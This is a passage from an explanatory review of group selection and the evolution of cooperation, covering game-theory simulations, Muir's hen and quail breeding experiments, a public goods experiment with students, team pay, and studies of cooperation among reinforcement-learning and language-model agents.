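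Players in the joint scenario evolved to open with high transfers and escalate with members of their own group, but to open low and de-escalate with outsiders. Games with outsiders contributed little to fitness, so selection on the strategies used in them was weak. Outsiders rarely gave much, so the response to a generous outsider could drift, and it ended at intermediate values. Outsiders therefore got some reciprocity, but not enough to sustain cooperation.

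Efferson and colleagues expect a larger effect if something keeps groups more different, and culture is the usual candidate. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* argues that migration between human groups was too high for genetic group selection to play a major part, but that newcomers who learn local customs don't erase the differences between groups. Copying the majority and punishing people who break local rules would both preserve these differences. *Why humans might help strangers* cites objections from models in which copying the majority makes helping less likely to evolve, and from others in which nonconformists replace conformists. The result with 4 to 7 percent doesn't depend on whether these objections are right.

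### An experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues compared the evolved strategies with the behaviour of people from the Perepka and the Ngenika, two horticultural groups living about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. They chose the region because people there live largely beyond the reach of state institutions. The two groups knew of each other, and nobody remembered any hostilities between them.

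Each pair played almost the same game as in the simulations, once. Both players received five kina, about half of a good day's wage for an informal labourer. The first player gave the second between zero and five kina, and the experimenter doubled the amount. Before learning how much the first player had given, the second player stated how much they would return for each of the six possible transfers. The experimenter then applied the second player's choice for the actual transfer and doubled the returned amount too. Players knew nothing about their partner except which group they came from. Each person played with a partner from only one of the groups.

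First players gave more to partners from their own group (36 players) than to outsiders (37 players), and the odds of a higher transfer were about six times as great within the group. Second players (36 with a partner from their own group, 34 with an outsider) returned more the more they had received, and they were more generous to their own group at every level of transfer. On average they escalated with their own group and de-escalated with outsiders. A few returned something to an outsider who had given nothing, which also fits the simulations, where mutation and chance leave some players with such strategies.

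The joint scenario predicts this pattern, and Efferson and colleagues say that no other scenario does so reliably. The other explanations can produce the same pattern, but under narrower conditions. Group competition alone produces it when migration is low, the order of events is favourable and contests are very sensitive to resources. Repetition alone produces it if ambiguous strategies are impossible, since cooperation then evolves in repeated games and selfishness in one-shot ones. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between the three explanations without the simulations, which are needed to judge which conditions are realistic.

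The experiment also measured behaviour, not its origin, so people may have learned to treat fellow group members well, regardless of their evolutionary history. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as an open question whether kindness to strangers is a misfiring of a psychology that evolved for small groups. Efferson and colleagues reject the version of this view based on repetition alone, because repetition did not produce cooperation in their model even among people who met again. Their argument depends on the model's assumption about which strategies can arise. The comparison also covers only two groups in one region, and Efferson and colleagues suggest studying how widely the pattern holds. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) has since applied the three-way comparison to language models.

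### When nobody can single out the cheat

Efferson and colleagues had players meet in pairs, where reciprocity is easiest. In a public goods game, players contribute to a common pot, the program multiplies the total, and everyone in the group gets an equal share. A player who stops contributing to punish a free rider therefore also hurts the rest of the group. Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, studied whether group conflict could support cooperation in this game when players know only the average contribution of the others.

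Each of the 27 strategies has three digits, which give the player's contribution when the others contribute nothing, half or everything on average. A digit of 0 means contributing nothing, 1 means half and 2 means everything. Straight lines between these three points give the responses to other averages. A free rider is 000, an unconditional contributor is 222, and 012 always matches the others' average. Players begin by expecting full contributions and then adjust until contributions stop changing.

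Zhang and Perc simulated 50 populations for 5,000 generations each. Each population had 20 groups of 20 players. In each generation, a group had a 20 percent chance of entering a conflict. The group with the larger average contribution was more likely to win, and was certain to win if the difference exceeded 0.1. The winners took the losers' place. Players then reproduced in proportion to their payoffs within the group, 1 percent of them switched to a random strategy, and 15 percent moved to another group.

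The average contribution fell from 0.5 to below 0.1 in the first 20 generations, then climbed to about 0.8. By then, about 90 percent of players used the strategy 002, which contributes nothing until the others give more than half, and gives everything if they all give everything. Starting with only free riders or only 012 players led to the same result. When Zhang and Perc allowed only unconditional strategies, contributions stayed near zero.

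Strategy 002 beat 012, although both are fair. The two strategies perform differently in groups that contain careless contributors. Take a group with one free rider, one unconditional contributor and 18 players who share a conditional strategy. If the 18 play 012, their contributions settle at 0.5, so the free rider keeps half an endowment more than each of them. If they play 002, their contributions fall to zero, and the free rider has no advantage over them. Groups of 002 players can still reach full contribution when no free rider is present, and then they win conflicts.

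The same calculation shows how group selection could be strong despite a high migration rate. The variance in contributions settled at about 0.12 between groups and 0.04 within them, so about three quarters of it lay between groups, although nine players in ten had the same strategy. Conditional strategies turn small differences in membership into large differences in behaviour, so a group of 20 with one free rider can contribute nothing while a neighbouring group contributes everything.

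Conditional strategies also make cooperation fragile. Suppose all 20 members of a group play 002 but expect contributions of 0.9 instead of 1. They contribute 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.2, and then nothing. Full cooperation in this model depends on all players initially expecting full contributions and never making a mistake. As expected, Zhang and Perc found more cooperation with frequent conflict, small groups and little migration. But the lowest probability of conflict they tried was 5 percent, so they did not show what conditional strategies achieve without conflict.

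Contests between groups don't always favour the group with the most contributors. *Beneficial laggards* modelled groups of five that, like lions, needed a certain number of hunters to catch large prey and also fought over territory. When only groups competed and they were fixed in place, the average number of hunters settled at the number needed. Adding competition between individuals lowered cooperation in a mixed population but raised it when groups were fixed in place. When members could stay out of the fights and fighting greatly reduced their payoffs, fewer of them hunted, too. When fighting reduced payoffs moderately, some members specialized in hunting and others in defence.

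### Groups whose neighbours exploit them

In all these models, cooperating makes a group stronger in a contest. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) removes this advantage. Its groups play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, so a cooperative group gives up some of its own payoff to benefit its neighbours. Defectors do better than cooperators within a group, and when every group plays every other, uncooperative groups also do better than cooperative ones.

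The model has 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals. The groups are arranged in a ring, and individuals never migrate between them. Individuals choose any level of cooperation between 0 and 1 and reproduce according to their payoffs within the group. Each group also plays the game with its two neighbours, using its members' average level of cooperation as its move. Each time a group splits in two at random, one half replaces a neighbour, which dies out.

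Whether cooperation lasted depended on how the program chose the group that split and the group that died.

| Who splits | Who dies | Does cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|
| A group with a high payoff, from anywhere on the ring | One of its neighbours, at random | No |
| A group chosen at random, or with a high payoff | Its neighbour with the lower payoff | Yes |
| The neighbour with the higher payoff | A group chosen at random, or with a low payoff | Yes |
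| One of the neighbours, at random | A group with a low payoff, from anywhere on the ring | No |

The payoffs at the edge of a cooperative region show why comparing neighbours matters. At the baseline benefit of 2.5 and cost of 1, if each group cooperates fully or not at all, a cooperative group deep inside the region earns 1.5 and one at the edge earns 0.25. The uncooperative group just across the border earns 1.25 because it exploits a cooperative neighbour, while an uncooperative group further away earns 0.

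If the uncooperative group at the border dies, its neighbours earn 0.25 and 0, and the cooperative one, with 0.25, replaces it. If the cooperative group at the edge dies, its neighbours earn 1.5 and 1.25, and the cooperative one, with 1.5, replaces it, so the cooperative region grows. If the program instead lets the highest-earning groups on the whole ring split and removes a neighbour at random, the highest-earning cooperative groups mostly replace other cooperative groups. The uncooperative group at the border earns 1.25 and the cooperative group at the edge earns 0.25, so the uncooperative group expands into the cooperative region far more often than the edge group expands outward.

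Ispolatov and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires comparison between neighbouring groups but not across the whole population. Comparison across the whole population sometimes reduced cooperation. When groups died first and a neighbour filled the gap, cooperation was highest if the program picked the dying group at random. When groups split first, some preference for high payoffs helped if selection within groups was fairly strong. Cooperation also increased when groups split less evenly, because this creates more differences between groups. On a square grid where each group had four neighbours, and with a benefit of 4.5, average cooperation was 0.59, or 0.51 when selection within groups was twice as strong.

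Efferson and colleagues, by contrast, found that cooperation did better when groups moved around. The results differ because the models differ in who benefits from a group's cooperation. In their model, cooperation makes the group itself richer, so a cooperative group gains most by facing uncooperative ones. On the ring, it makes the group's neighbours richer, so a cooperative group needs cooperative neighbours. The ring model also leaves out migration, which was one of the main obstacles to cooperation in Efferson and colleagues' model.

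### Punishment without group selection

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that people can cooperate in groups without any competition between groups, if they sometimes punish free riders. The standard objection is that punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. A person who contributes but leaves the punishing to others does better, so punishers should disappear, and cooperation with them. Many theorists brought in group selection, usually cultural, to solve this second free-rider problem.

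Krasnow and colleagues changed how punishment works. Each player has one gene for the probability of contributing unprompted and another for the probability of punishing any given free rider. A punished player remembers the punisher and always contributes when the punisher is in the group. Punishing costs 1 and takes only 0.9 from the free rider, so players can't gain on a free rider just by punishing. Contributing costs 1 and gives every member of the group, including the contributor, between 0.2 and 1, depending on the simulation.

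Punishing a free rider can then raise the punisher's own payoff. If each contribution gives everyone 0.8 and two players can expect to meet 50 more times, a punisher who gives up 1 can expect to gain 40 if the free rider starts contributing. Other members gain the same 40 without punishing, but each has a reason to punish if nobody else is likely to.

Krasnow and colleagues ran 6,000 simulations, each lasting 10,000 generations, with players sorted into populations of ten groups of 5 to 25 players. Groups stayed together for life or formed afresh every round. Offspring went to random places across all the populations, so successful groups did not pass on their membership. In a typical run with groups of five, players evolved to punish about 20 percent of free riders, which gave a 59 percent chance that at least one of a free rider's four groupmates would punish. About 90 percent of players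 contributed without prompting. In groups of 20, players punished only about 10 percent of free riders, but contributions still reached 90 percent or more.

Krasnow and colleagues then repeated all 6,000 simulations with players who could not remember who had punished them. The average probability of punishing fell from 7.9 to 1.4 percent, and in the typical case unprompted contributions fell to 2 or 3 percent. Punishment had evolved because it got others to contribute. It evolved to somewhat higher levels when groups re-formed every round, since punishers kept meeting people they had not yet punished.

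This is good evidence that cooperation within groups does not require competition between them, at least in games with returns as high as these. In a group of 20, a contribution of 1 returns 16 to the group, including 0.8 to the contributor, so free riding saves only 0.2. Efferson and colleagues only doubled transfers, and none of the gain returned to the giver. In the punishment model, the size of the benefit accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in unprompted contributions between simulations.

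The model also fixes how players react to punishment. After being punished once, players act as though the punisher will punish every future offence, although a typical player punishes only one offence in five or ten. Mutants that ignore punishment cannot arise. Efferson and colleagues criticize this kind of restriction in models of repeated play, where leaving out one class of mutants made cooperation look secure. Free riders who ignored punishment would often be penalized, so cooperation might survive, but the simulations do not test this.

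Punishment and group competition can also work together. Efferson and colleagues list a tendency to punish people who break norms as one of the things that can give a one-shot game several equilibria. Group competition could then favour groups that have settled on cooperation, as it does with repeated play. Krasnow and colleagues argue that punishers in their model don't need group competition, because the cooperation they bring about makes up for what they lose by punishing. But players in that model can punish only free riders, and Krasnow and colleagues left the punishment of cooperators for future work. Earlier theorists turned to group selection partly because punishment can sustain any custom, harmful or useful, when people who fail to punish are also punished.

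## Experiments with animals and people

Animal breeders can breed from whole cages instead of from the best individuals, which is the kind of rule that Ladley and colleagues programmed. But breeders don't choose the payoffs and can't read their animals' strategies. People in a laboratory can understand the selection rule and change their behaviour before it removes anyone.

### Laying hens selected by the cage

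Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and egg producers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, began an experiment to test whether breeding could solve the problem instead. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a line of White Leghorns in which the hens in each cage had the same father. Muir kept or rejected each family as a unit, based on its members' survival and egg production. An unselected control line lived in single-bird cages.

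| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in a cage | 91 | 237 |

If the hens of generation 6 had laid at the old rate over their 348 days of life, they would have produced about 181 eggs each, so longer life explains roughly 60 percent of the gain in eggs. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, while the laying rate kept rising by about 4 percent per generation.

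By generation 6, the selected hens in shared cages died no more often than the control hens in single cages (9.1 percent), where no other bird could attack them. Muir concluded that group selection may have made beak trimming unnecessary.

In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the behaviour of the selected line, the control line it came from, and a commercial strain after seven generations. In cages of 12 hens with intact beaks, the selected hens attacked and threatened one another least and the commercial hens most. But selected and control hens did not differ in contests between pairs, and the selected males were more aggressive than the control males and dominated them. Muir's rule was based on what happened in hens' cages, so it had no direct effect on how males fought.

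### What happened to the "best layers"

In a popular version of the story, Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), David Sloan Wilson describes a second experiment in which Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage. After several generations, a photographed cage contained three hens, because the other six had been killed. Wilson explains that the best layer in each cage was the biggest bully, which laid well by suppressing the others.

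Craig and Muir describe no such line. Their most aggressive hens came from the commercial strain, and a set of university lecture slides, *Genetic improvement of socially affected traits*, labels the commercial hens in Muir's mortality data "individually selected". In the interview with Wilson, Muir says that commercial breeders moved their birds to single cages to measure their egg laying, because nobody could tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg. A hen living alone can't lay more by bullying others, but aggression could still have increased as a side effect of breeding for eggs, since nothing in a single cage selects against it.

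Published accounts disagree about which hens were used for comparison. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) states that both kinds of selection started from the same base population of hens and that individual selection worsened survival. If the comparison was with the commercial strain, its hens also differed in ancestry and in every other trait the company had bred for, so the photographs make the effect of individual selection look better established than it is.

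Other evidence on egg production is mixed. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites work in which selection for more eggs and earlier laying produced more dominant and aggressive hens. It also cites a study in which hens that used feed efficiently were less aggressive than inefficient ones.

Muir's experiments with Japanese quail are a better test of individual selection. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes two lines that Muir bred for weight at six weeks, with limited access to food. In one line, he chose birds only for their genes' effect on their own weight. After 23 cycles of selection, these birds were no heavier, and deaths rose by about 0.32 per hatch with each cycle. In the other line, he also counted the effect of a bird's genes on its cage-mates, and weight rose by about 0.52 grams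 per cycle.

Animals bred for group performance can also do badly when mixed with ordinary ones. Muir says that a pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, improved its animals' wellbeing very quickly with this method, but that its new owners got rid of the pigs because they lost fights with ordinary pigs. Migration causes the same problem in models of competing groups, where cooperators do well only while they mostly meet each other.

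### How much of the result is kinship

Muir caged related hens together. Hens with the same father but different mothers have a relatedness of 1/4. If they are housed in cages of nine, the size that *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* gives for the experiment, about a third of the genetic variation lies between cages, compared with a ninth if hens are caged at random. Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection* quotes Wilson and Wilson as saying that kinship matters because "it increases genetic variation among groups".

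The hen experiment can't separate the effect of kinship from that of selecting whole cages, since Muir did both. His estimates for quail make it possible to calculate the two effects separately. The calculation gives each bird two genetic effects, one on its own weight and one on the weight of each of its 15 cage-mates. The estimates are:

- The direct effects have a variance of 24.6.
- The social effects have a variance of 1.04.
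- The covariance between the two is −1.2, so genes that make a bird heavier tend to make its cage-mates lighter.

If a breeder picks the heaviest birds from cages of unrelated birds, the change in average weight is proportional to 24.6 + 15 × (−1.2) = 6.6. Harm to cage-mates cancels almost three quarters of the gain. If the covariance were below −1.64 instead of −1.2, breeding from the heaviest birds would make the next generation lighter.

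A bird's total effect on the flock is its direct effect plus 15 times its social effect. The variance of this total is 24.6 + 2 × 15 × (−1.2) + 15² × 1.04 = 222.6, compared with 24.6 for the direct effect alone, so a breeder who could select on the total would have far more variation to use. Breeders can do this by selecting whole cages. They can also house relatives together, because a bird's cage-mates then carry some of the same harmful genes and the bird suffers from their effects.

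The following expected gains in weight are calculated with the formulas from the lecture slides, assuming equally strong selection, and are relative to individual selection among unrelated birds, which is set to 1.

| Cage-mates | Selecting individuals | Selecting whole cages |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | 5 |
| Half-siblings | 8 | 14 |

Kinship helps more than cage selection here, though the two work best together. Waibel and colleagues crossed the same two factors in robot experiments, and there too the make-up of the team often mattered more than the level of selection.

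Muir and colleagues tested the effect of kinship. They raised quail in cages of 16, either with half-siblings or with birds from 16 different fathers, and selected individuals in both cases. The selection score included relatives' weights, so in kin cages it also took cage-mates into account, with about 23 percent of the emphasis that full group selection would give them. A bird that died counted as weighing nothing. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per cycle of selection in kin cages. The gain of 0.13 grams in random cages was not distinguishable from zero. In the second half of the experiment, 6.6 percent of birds died in kin cages and 8.5 percent in random ones.

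Group selection can work without kinship, as the table suggests. The population geneticist Michael Wade showed this in the 1970s with flour beetles, which live and breed in small containers of flour. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that Wade formed groups at random and selected them for larger or smaller populations. The populations changed in the intended direction in both cases, while individual selection had no effect. Muir is less positive about random groups, writing that group selection "does not work very well" in them but does no harm.

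As a student, Muir had also selected flour beetles for survival in a group with little food. They evolved to grow faster, turn into pupae first and eat the pupae that developed more slowly. He says this result led him to work with hens.

In these experiments the breeder decides which groups reproduce, but groups of bacteria can succeed or fail without a breeder. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* quickly uses up the oxygen in a liquid except near the surface. As Scientific American describes, some mutants secrete a polymer that holds bacteria together in a floating mat. Bacteria in the mat that make no polymer also get oxygen. If there are too many of these free riders, the mat sinks and all the bacteria in it die. Some theorists attribute the polymer-makers' success to kin selection, since the bacteria in a mat are close relatives.

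### Eliminating groups of people

Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, had 168 students at the University of Valencia play a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, every player divided 50 units between a private account and a group account. Each unit in the group account paid 0.5 units to each of the four members, so the group received 2 units but the giver got back only 0.5. Each player earned 100 units per round if everyone gave everything and 50 if nobody gave anything.

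The game had two blocks of ten rounds. Players saw the contributions of the others in their group, but not who made them. The treatments differed in what happened after round 10, and everyone except the baseline players knew from the start what would happen then.

| Treatment | After round 10 | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The same game continues or restarts | 35% | 25% |
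| Group comparison | Groups learn whether they are in the top two thirds by earnings | 42% | 35% |
| Individual elimination | The lowest-earning third of players stop playing, and the rest form new groups | 36% | 23% |
| Group elimination | The lowest-earning third of groups stop playing | 92% | 62% |

Eliminated players still received 50 units per round but couldn't contribute. Only group elimination raised contributions significantly. Since contributions did not rise significantly in the comparison treatment, rivalry or the wish to rank well was probably not enough to raise them. The threat of removal alone cannot explain the rise either, because individual elimination carried the same threat without a significant effect. Under individual elimination, contributing lowers a player's earnings relative to the others and so makes removal more likely.

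Standard economic theory predicts no contributions in any treatment. If everyone free rides in the second block, surviving groups earn 50 per round, the same as eliminated players, so players gain nothing by surviving. The players evidently expected survivors to earn more than that. Survivors contributed 62 percent on average and earned about 81 per round, or 310 more than eliminated players over ten rounds.

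Even so, money alone may not explain the contributions. A player who gave nothing in the first block while the other three gave everything would have gained 250 units. Free riding would have to raise the chance of elimination by about 80 percentage points for the 310 units at stake to outweigh this gain. The others could also have punished a free rider by giving less, which makes free riding less attractive. Eckel and colleagues didn't ask players what they expected, and they leave open whether the threat strengthened group identity or triggered some other reaction.

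Cooperation lasted only for a time after the threat ended. In the group elimination treatment, contributions fell from 85 percent at the start of the second block to 28 percent at the end. In round 20, no two treatments differed significantly, and only two of the eight surviving groups still contributed more than half.

### Selection and incentive

The treatment that Eckel and colleagues call group-level selection had its largest effect before any group left. Contributions averaged 92 percent in the first block, when every group was still playing, so the players were responding to a rule they had only read about. When the rule later removed a third of the groups, there was little variation to select on, since the losing groups had contributed only slightly less than the winners, and the difference was not significant.

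In a genetic algorithm, behavior changes only after selection. A bit string can't adjust to the selection rule in advance, so the first generation plays the same way under any rule, and cooperation rises only as the program replaces strategies. Muir's hens could learn whom to avoid, but not that the breeder was counting eggs by the cage. Their descendants pecked less because peaceful families had left more offspring.

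| Design | How behaviour changes | What it can show about the evolution of strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Copies of successful strategies replace others | Which strategies a selection rule favours, if the payoffs and possible mutations are right |
| Breeding experiment | Offspring of selected animals replace others | Whether animals carry enough inherited variation for the rule to act on, and how fast they change |
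| Public goods game with elimination | The same people react to a threat | How people respond to competition between groups, whatever the origin of that response |
| Pay experiment in a firm | The same staff react to a reward, and some may leave | How a reward changes work, and over longer periods who stays |

The difference affects how long a result should last. An incentive can work from the first round, but its effect can fade within ten rounds of its removal, as it did in Valencia. Selection takes generations, but it changes the population, so its effect need not disappear as soon as the rule is removed. That effect may still erode if individual selection takes over, because free riders then have the advantage again.

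The human experiments also provide only limited evidence about the past. Darwin's argument about tribes concerns which people leave descendants, and the Valencia experiment did not include reproduction. Eckel and colleagues write that their result supports the idea that competition between groups helped cultivate human cooperation. The support is indirect, because the result shows that people today readily cooperate when their group is under threat. Efferson and colleagues' experiment in Papua New Guinea has the same limit because it also measured present behaviour.

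### Team pay

Ladley, Wilkinson and Young advised firms to reward teams in most kinds of work. They based this advice on a simulation of selection, but a bonus is an incentive, and free riding works differently under the two. When the program copies a winning group, it copies every member once, so a member who contributed nothing gains no advantage. When a firm pays a winning team, an idle member gets the same bonus as the others and has also saved the effort.

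Team size matters for the same reason. Suppose one person's extra work adds 100 euros to a bonus that the team shares equally. The worker gets 25 euros of it in a team of four, but only 10 in a team of ten. A worker who thinks only of money will do the work for an individual bonus if the effort is worth less than 100 euros to them, but for the team bonus only if it is worth less than 25 or 10.

The Valencia baseline resembles such a bonus, because the group account pays all members equally whatever they put in. Players contributed 35 percent on average, and less as the rounds went on. Telling groups how they ranked made no significant difference. Contributions came close to the maximum only when the lowest-earning groups stood to lose something. These results support the advice when teams compete for a reward that matters to them, but give much less support to sharing out a team's results.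 The players were also anonymous students who met for 90 minutes, whereas colleagues can see who is slacking, talk to them and help them.

Evidence from workplaces is more favourable to the advice, since the systematic review that Ladley later co-wrote supported collective pay. But an average across studies can't show whether this holds for large teams, where free riding should hurt most, or for jobs with easily measured individual work, where individual pay should do best.

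Relations between colleagues may determine whether free riding is a problem. In *Team Incentives, Social Cohesion, and Performance*, Delfgaauw, Dur and colleagues (2019) studied team pay and social cohesion together in a natural field experiment, in which people do their usual jobs. A close-knit team has more reason to work for a shared bonus, because its members care about one another's pay or fear one another's disapproval. The genetic algorithm leaves this out, since its players respond only to their partners' moves.

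Pay can also work by selection if it changes who joins or leaves a firm. Wilson recalls that after a lecture on the hens, a woman told him that the aggressive cage described her university department, which rewarded individual achievement but not collaboration. Its members may have become less helpful, or the helpful ones may have left and been replaced by people like those who stayed. Only the second is selection. To tell the two apart, a pay experiment would have to run long enough to record departures and new hires.

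## Experiments with learning agents and language models

Agents trained by reinforcement learning adjust their behaviour to collect more reward, and they can also evolve. The bit strings in a genetic algorithm evolve but don't learn, while the students in Valencia learned without evolving. Wang, Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind combined learning and evolution in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018). Their agents learned how to behave while selection slowly changed what they found rewarding.

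### Learning fast and evolving slowly

Five agents at a time moved around a grid for 1,000 steps and earned a point for each apple they picked. An agent could also tag another, which cost the tagger 1 point and the target 50. Wang and colleagues used two games:

- **Cleanup.** Apples grow only if someone clears waste from a separate part of the map. Cleaning earns nothing, and each game starts with no apples.
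- **Harvest.** Apples grow back faster where other apples are nearby, and never where none remain. Picking quickly benefits the picker but strips the field.

Each agent has two neural networks. The policy network chooses its moves. The reward network, which has only two hidden units, takes in the recent earnings of all five players and produces an extra reward, which the program adds to the agent's own points. An agent whose reward network gives it a positive reward when other players earn apples can therefore learn to clean.

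The policy network learns during play from the combined reward. The reward network changes only by copying and mutation, and selection counts only real points. Rewarding the policy network for other players' apples therefore helps a reward network survive only if it leads to more apples. The program waits 4 million steps before selecting, so that the reward network has time to affect what the policy network learns.

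Wang and colleagues varied which agents played together and which shared a reward network. Random matching drew five agents from a population of 50. Assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. Rank depended on time spent cleaning in Cleanup and on earning less than the group average in Harvest.

| Reward network | Matching | Points that decide its survival | Total score of the five players |
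|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | | 0 in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| None | Assortative | | The same |
| One per agent | Random | The agent's own | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | Assortative | The agent's own | Very high in both |
| One shared by all five | Random | The group's total | As high as with assortative matching |

The score of 400 in Harvest is what five agents get by picking as fast as they can.

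Assortment without a reward network did not help learning agents, although it strongly favours cooperation among fixed strategies. A cooperative bit string keeps cooperating when it is matched with others like it, but a learning agent placed among cleaners soon learns that it earns more by leaving the cleaning to them. Assortment therefore helps only if the agent inherits something that keeps it from learning this.

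With random matching, individual reward networks evolved to be selfish, because an agent whose network rewards cleaning provides apples for four others who don't clean, and the four outscore it.

The shared network's success probably comes mostly from the sharing rather than from group selection. All five players carry the same reward network, much as every member of a clonal robot team carries the same genome. The group's total is five times the average score of its members, so ranking shared networks by their holders' average individual scores would give the same order. To isolate the effect of group scoring, Wang and colleagues would have needed a condition, which they did not run, in which five different reward networks were all scored by the group's total.

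Wang and colleagues point out that their method is not a standard case of multilevel selection, because policy networks constantly switch between reward networks. Policies still compete on individual scores. They compare the shared reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread separately from the people who follow it.

The evolved norms differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two hidden units had large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents there also had to stop one another from taking too many apples. In both games, agents could see exactly what everyone else earned, which real agents usually cannot.

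Two members of the team, Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, later worked on the evolution of cooperation among language models.

### Two teams of language models

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Filippo Tonini and Lukas Galke tested whether combining repetition with group competition raises cooperation among language models, as it did in simulations by Efferson and colleagues. Six copies of one model formed two teams of three and played prisoner's dilemma matches that could last several rounds, though players could leave early. The prompts called the moves "action_a" and "action_b" so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the choice.

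| Condition | Opponents | Matches per tournament | Goal stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated interaction | All five other players, without teams | 15 | Highest personal score |
| Group competition | The three players on the other team | 9 | Highest group score |
| Combined | All five other players | 15 | Highest group and personal score |

Tonini and Galke ran five tournaments per condition with each of three small open models. The table gives the share of cooperative moves, with the share for opening moves in brackets.

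| Model | Repeated interaction | Group competition | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi4 | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined condition, but Cogito cooperated most when it played only against the other team. Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito understood the game less well, since it did worst on questions about the rules, the state of play and the opponent's behaviour.

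Tonini and Galke tested only whether the combined condition beat the better of the other two. In the effect that Efferson and colleagues called super-additive, the combined condition exceeded the sum of the other two. Phi4's 43 percent is more than the sum of 21 and 13, but Qwen3's 32 percent is well below the sum of 22 and 23. The sum is a rough standard here, because every condition included repetition, competition or both. The group competition condition also included repetition, since its matches could last many rounds.

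Teammates played each other only in the combined condition, in 6 of its 15 matches. Two teammates earn 6 points between them per round if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. A player trying to raise its group's score should therefore cooperate with a teammate even in a single round, and most of the extra cooperation did come from matches between teammates. These payoffs may also explain the opening moves, since a player who doesn't yet know its opponent's team has a two in five chance of facing a teammate.

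The stated goal changed along with the opponents, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Other work suggests the goal matters a good deal. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether five newer models would contribute to a shared fund that protects against a possible disaster. Four of the five contributed even when there was no risk of disaster. Rewording the prompt in neutral terms did not change this, but most models contributed less when told that only their own payoff mattered.

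The agents in Tonini and Galke's tournaments revise their plans every five rounds, so they can adapt during a tournament, but they do not evolve. No strategy is copied or mutated, no later generation inherits the plans, and the losing team faces no consequence beyond the loss. The results show how three models respond to instructions about teams, much as the Valencia experiment showed how students respond to a threat.

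The sample is also small, with five tournaments per condition, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for Qwen3's opening moves overlap (31 to 47 percent in the combined condition and 20 to 34 percent with repetition alone). The paper's payoff table gives 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector, while the prompt gives 1 and 0. This discrepancy probably made little difference to how the agents played, because both sets of payoffs define a prisoner's dilemma and the sample match record in the prompt uses the prompt's figures.

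### Selecting language-model agents by their own scores

In other studies, language-model agents do pass strategies on. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which a donor gives up part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Partners changed every round, and donors saw information about the recipient's reputation. The six highest-scoring agents survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after seeing the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those running Gemini 1.5.

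These changes may not come from selection. A language model does not alter strategies at random, as a bit flip does, and it may tend to write strategies that are more generous or more selfish than the ones it read. In the Price equation, this tendency belongs to the term for differences between offspring and their parents. A tendency toward generosity can raise cooperation even if survivors are chosen at random. The agents also knew that the better half would survive, so they could adjust their play to the rule.

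*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a design that addresses both problems by including a neutral condition without selection and using agents that don't know the rules of the market they trade in. Differences between the neutral and selected populations can then be attributed to selection.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked language models to write complete strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. The models then turned the strategies into code, which competed in an evolving population. Such a strategy is as fixed as a bit string, though it can be far more complicated. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the procedure with four newer models and reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations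 of model and prompt.

As in older simulations, the length of the game matters. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes tournaments in which agents reproduced according to their average score per move. Reciprocating strategies could thrive when each round had a 10 percent chance of being the last, but exploitative ones spread when the chance was 75 percent. That leaves a 25 percent chance of another round, well below the 50 percent that tit for tat needs with the usual payoffs.

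*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* reports on 50 GPT-4o agents that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on different networks, with prompts that replicated and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation lasted on all the networks but fluctuated most when all agents were connected to each other or to one central agent. It was highest on networks where a few agents had many connections and most had few. Prompts in Hindi drifted towards defection, while English prompts stayed balanced.

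### Small groups and large ones

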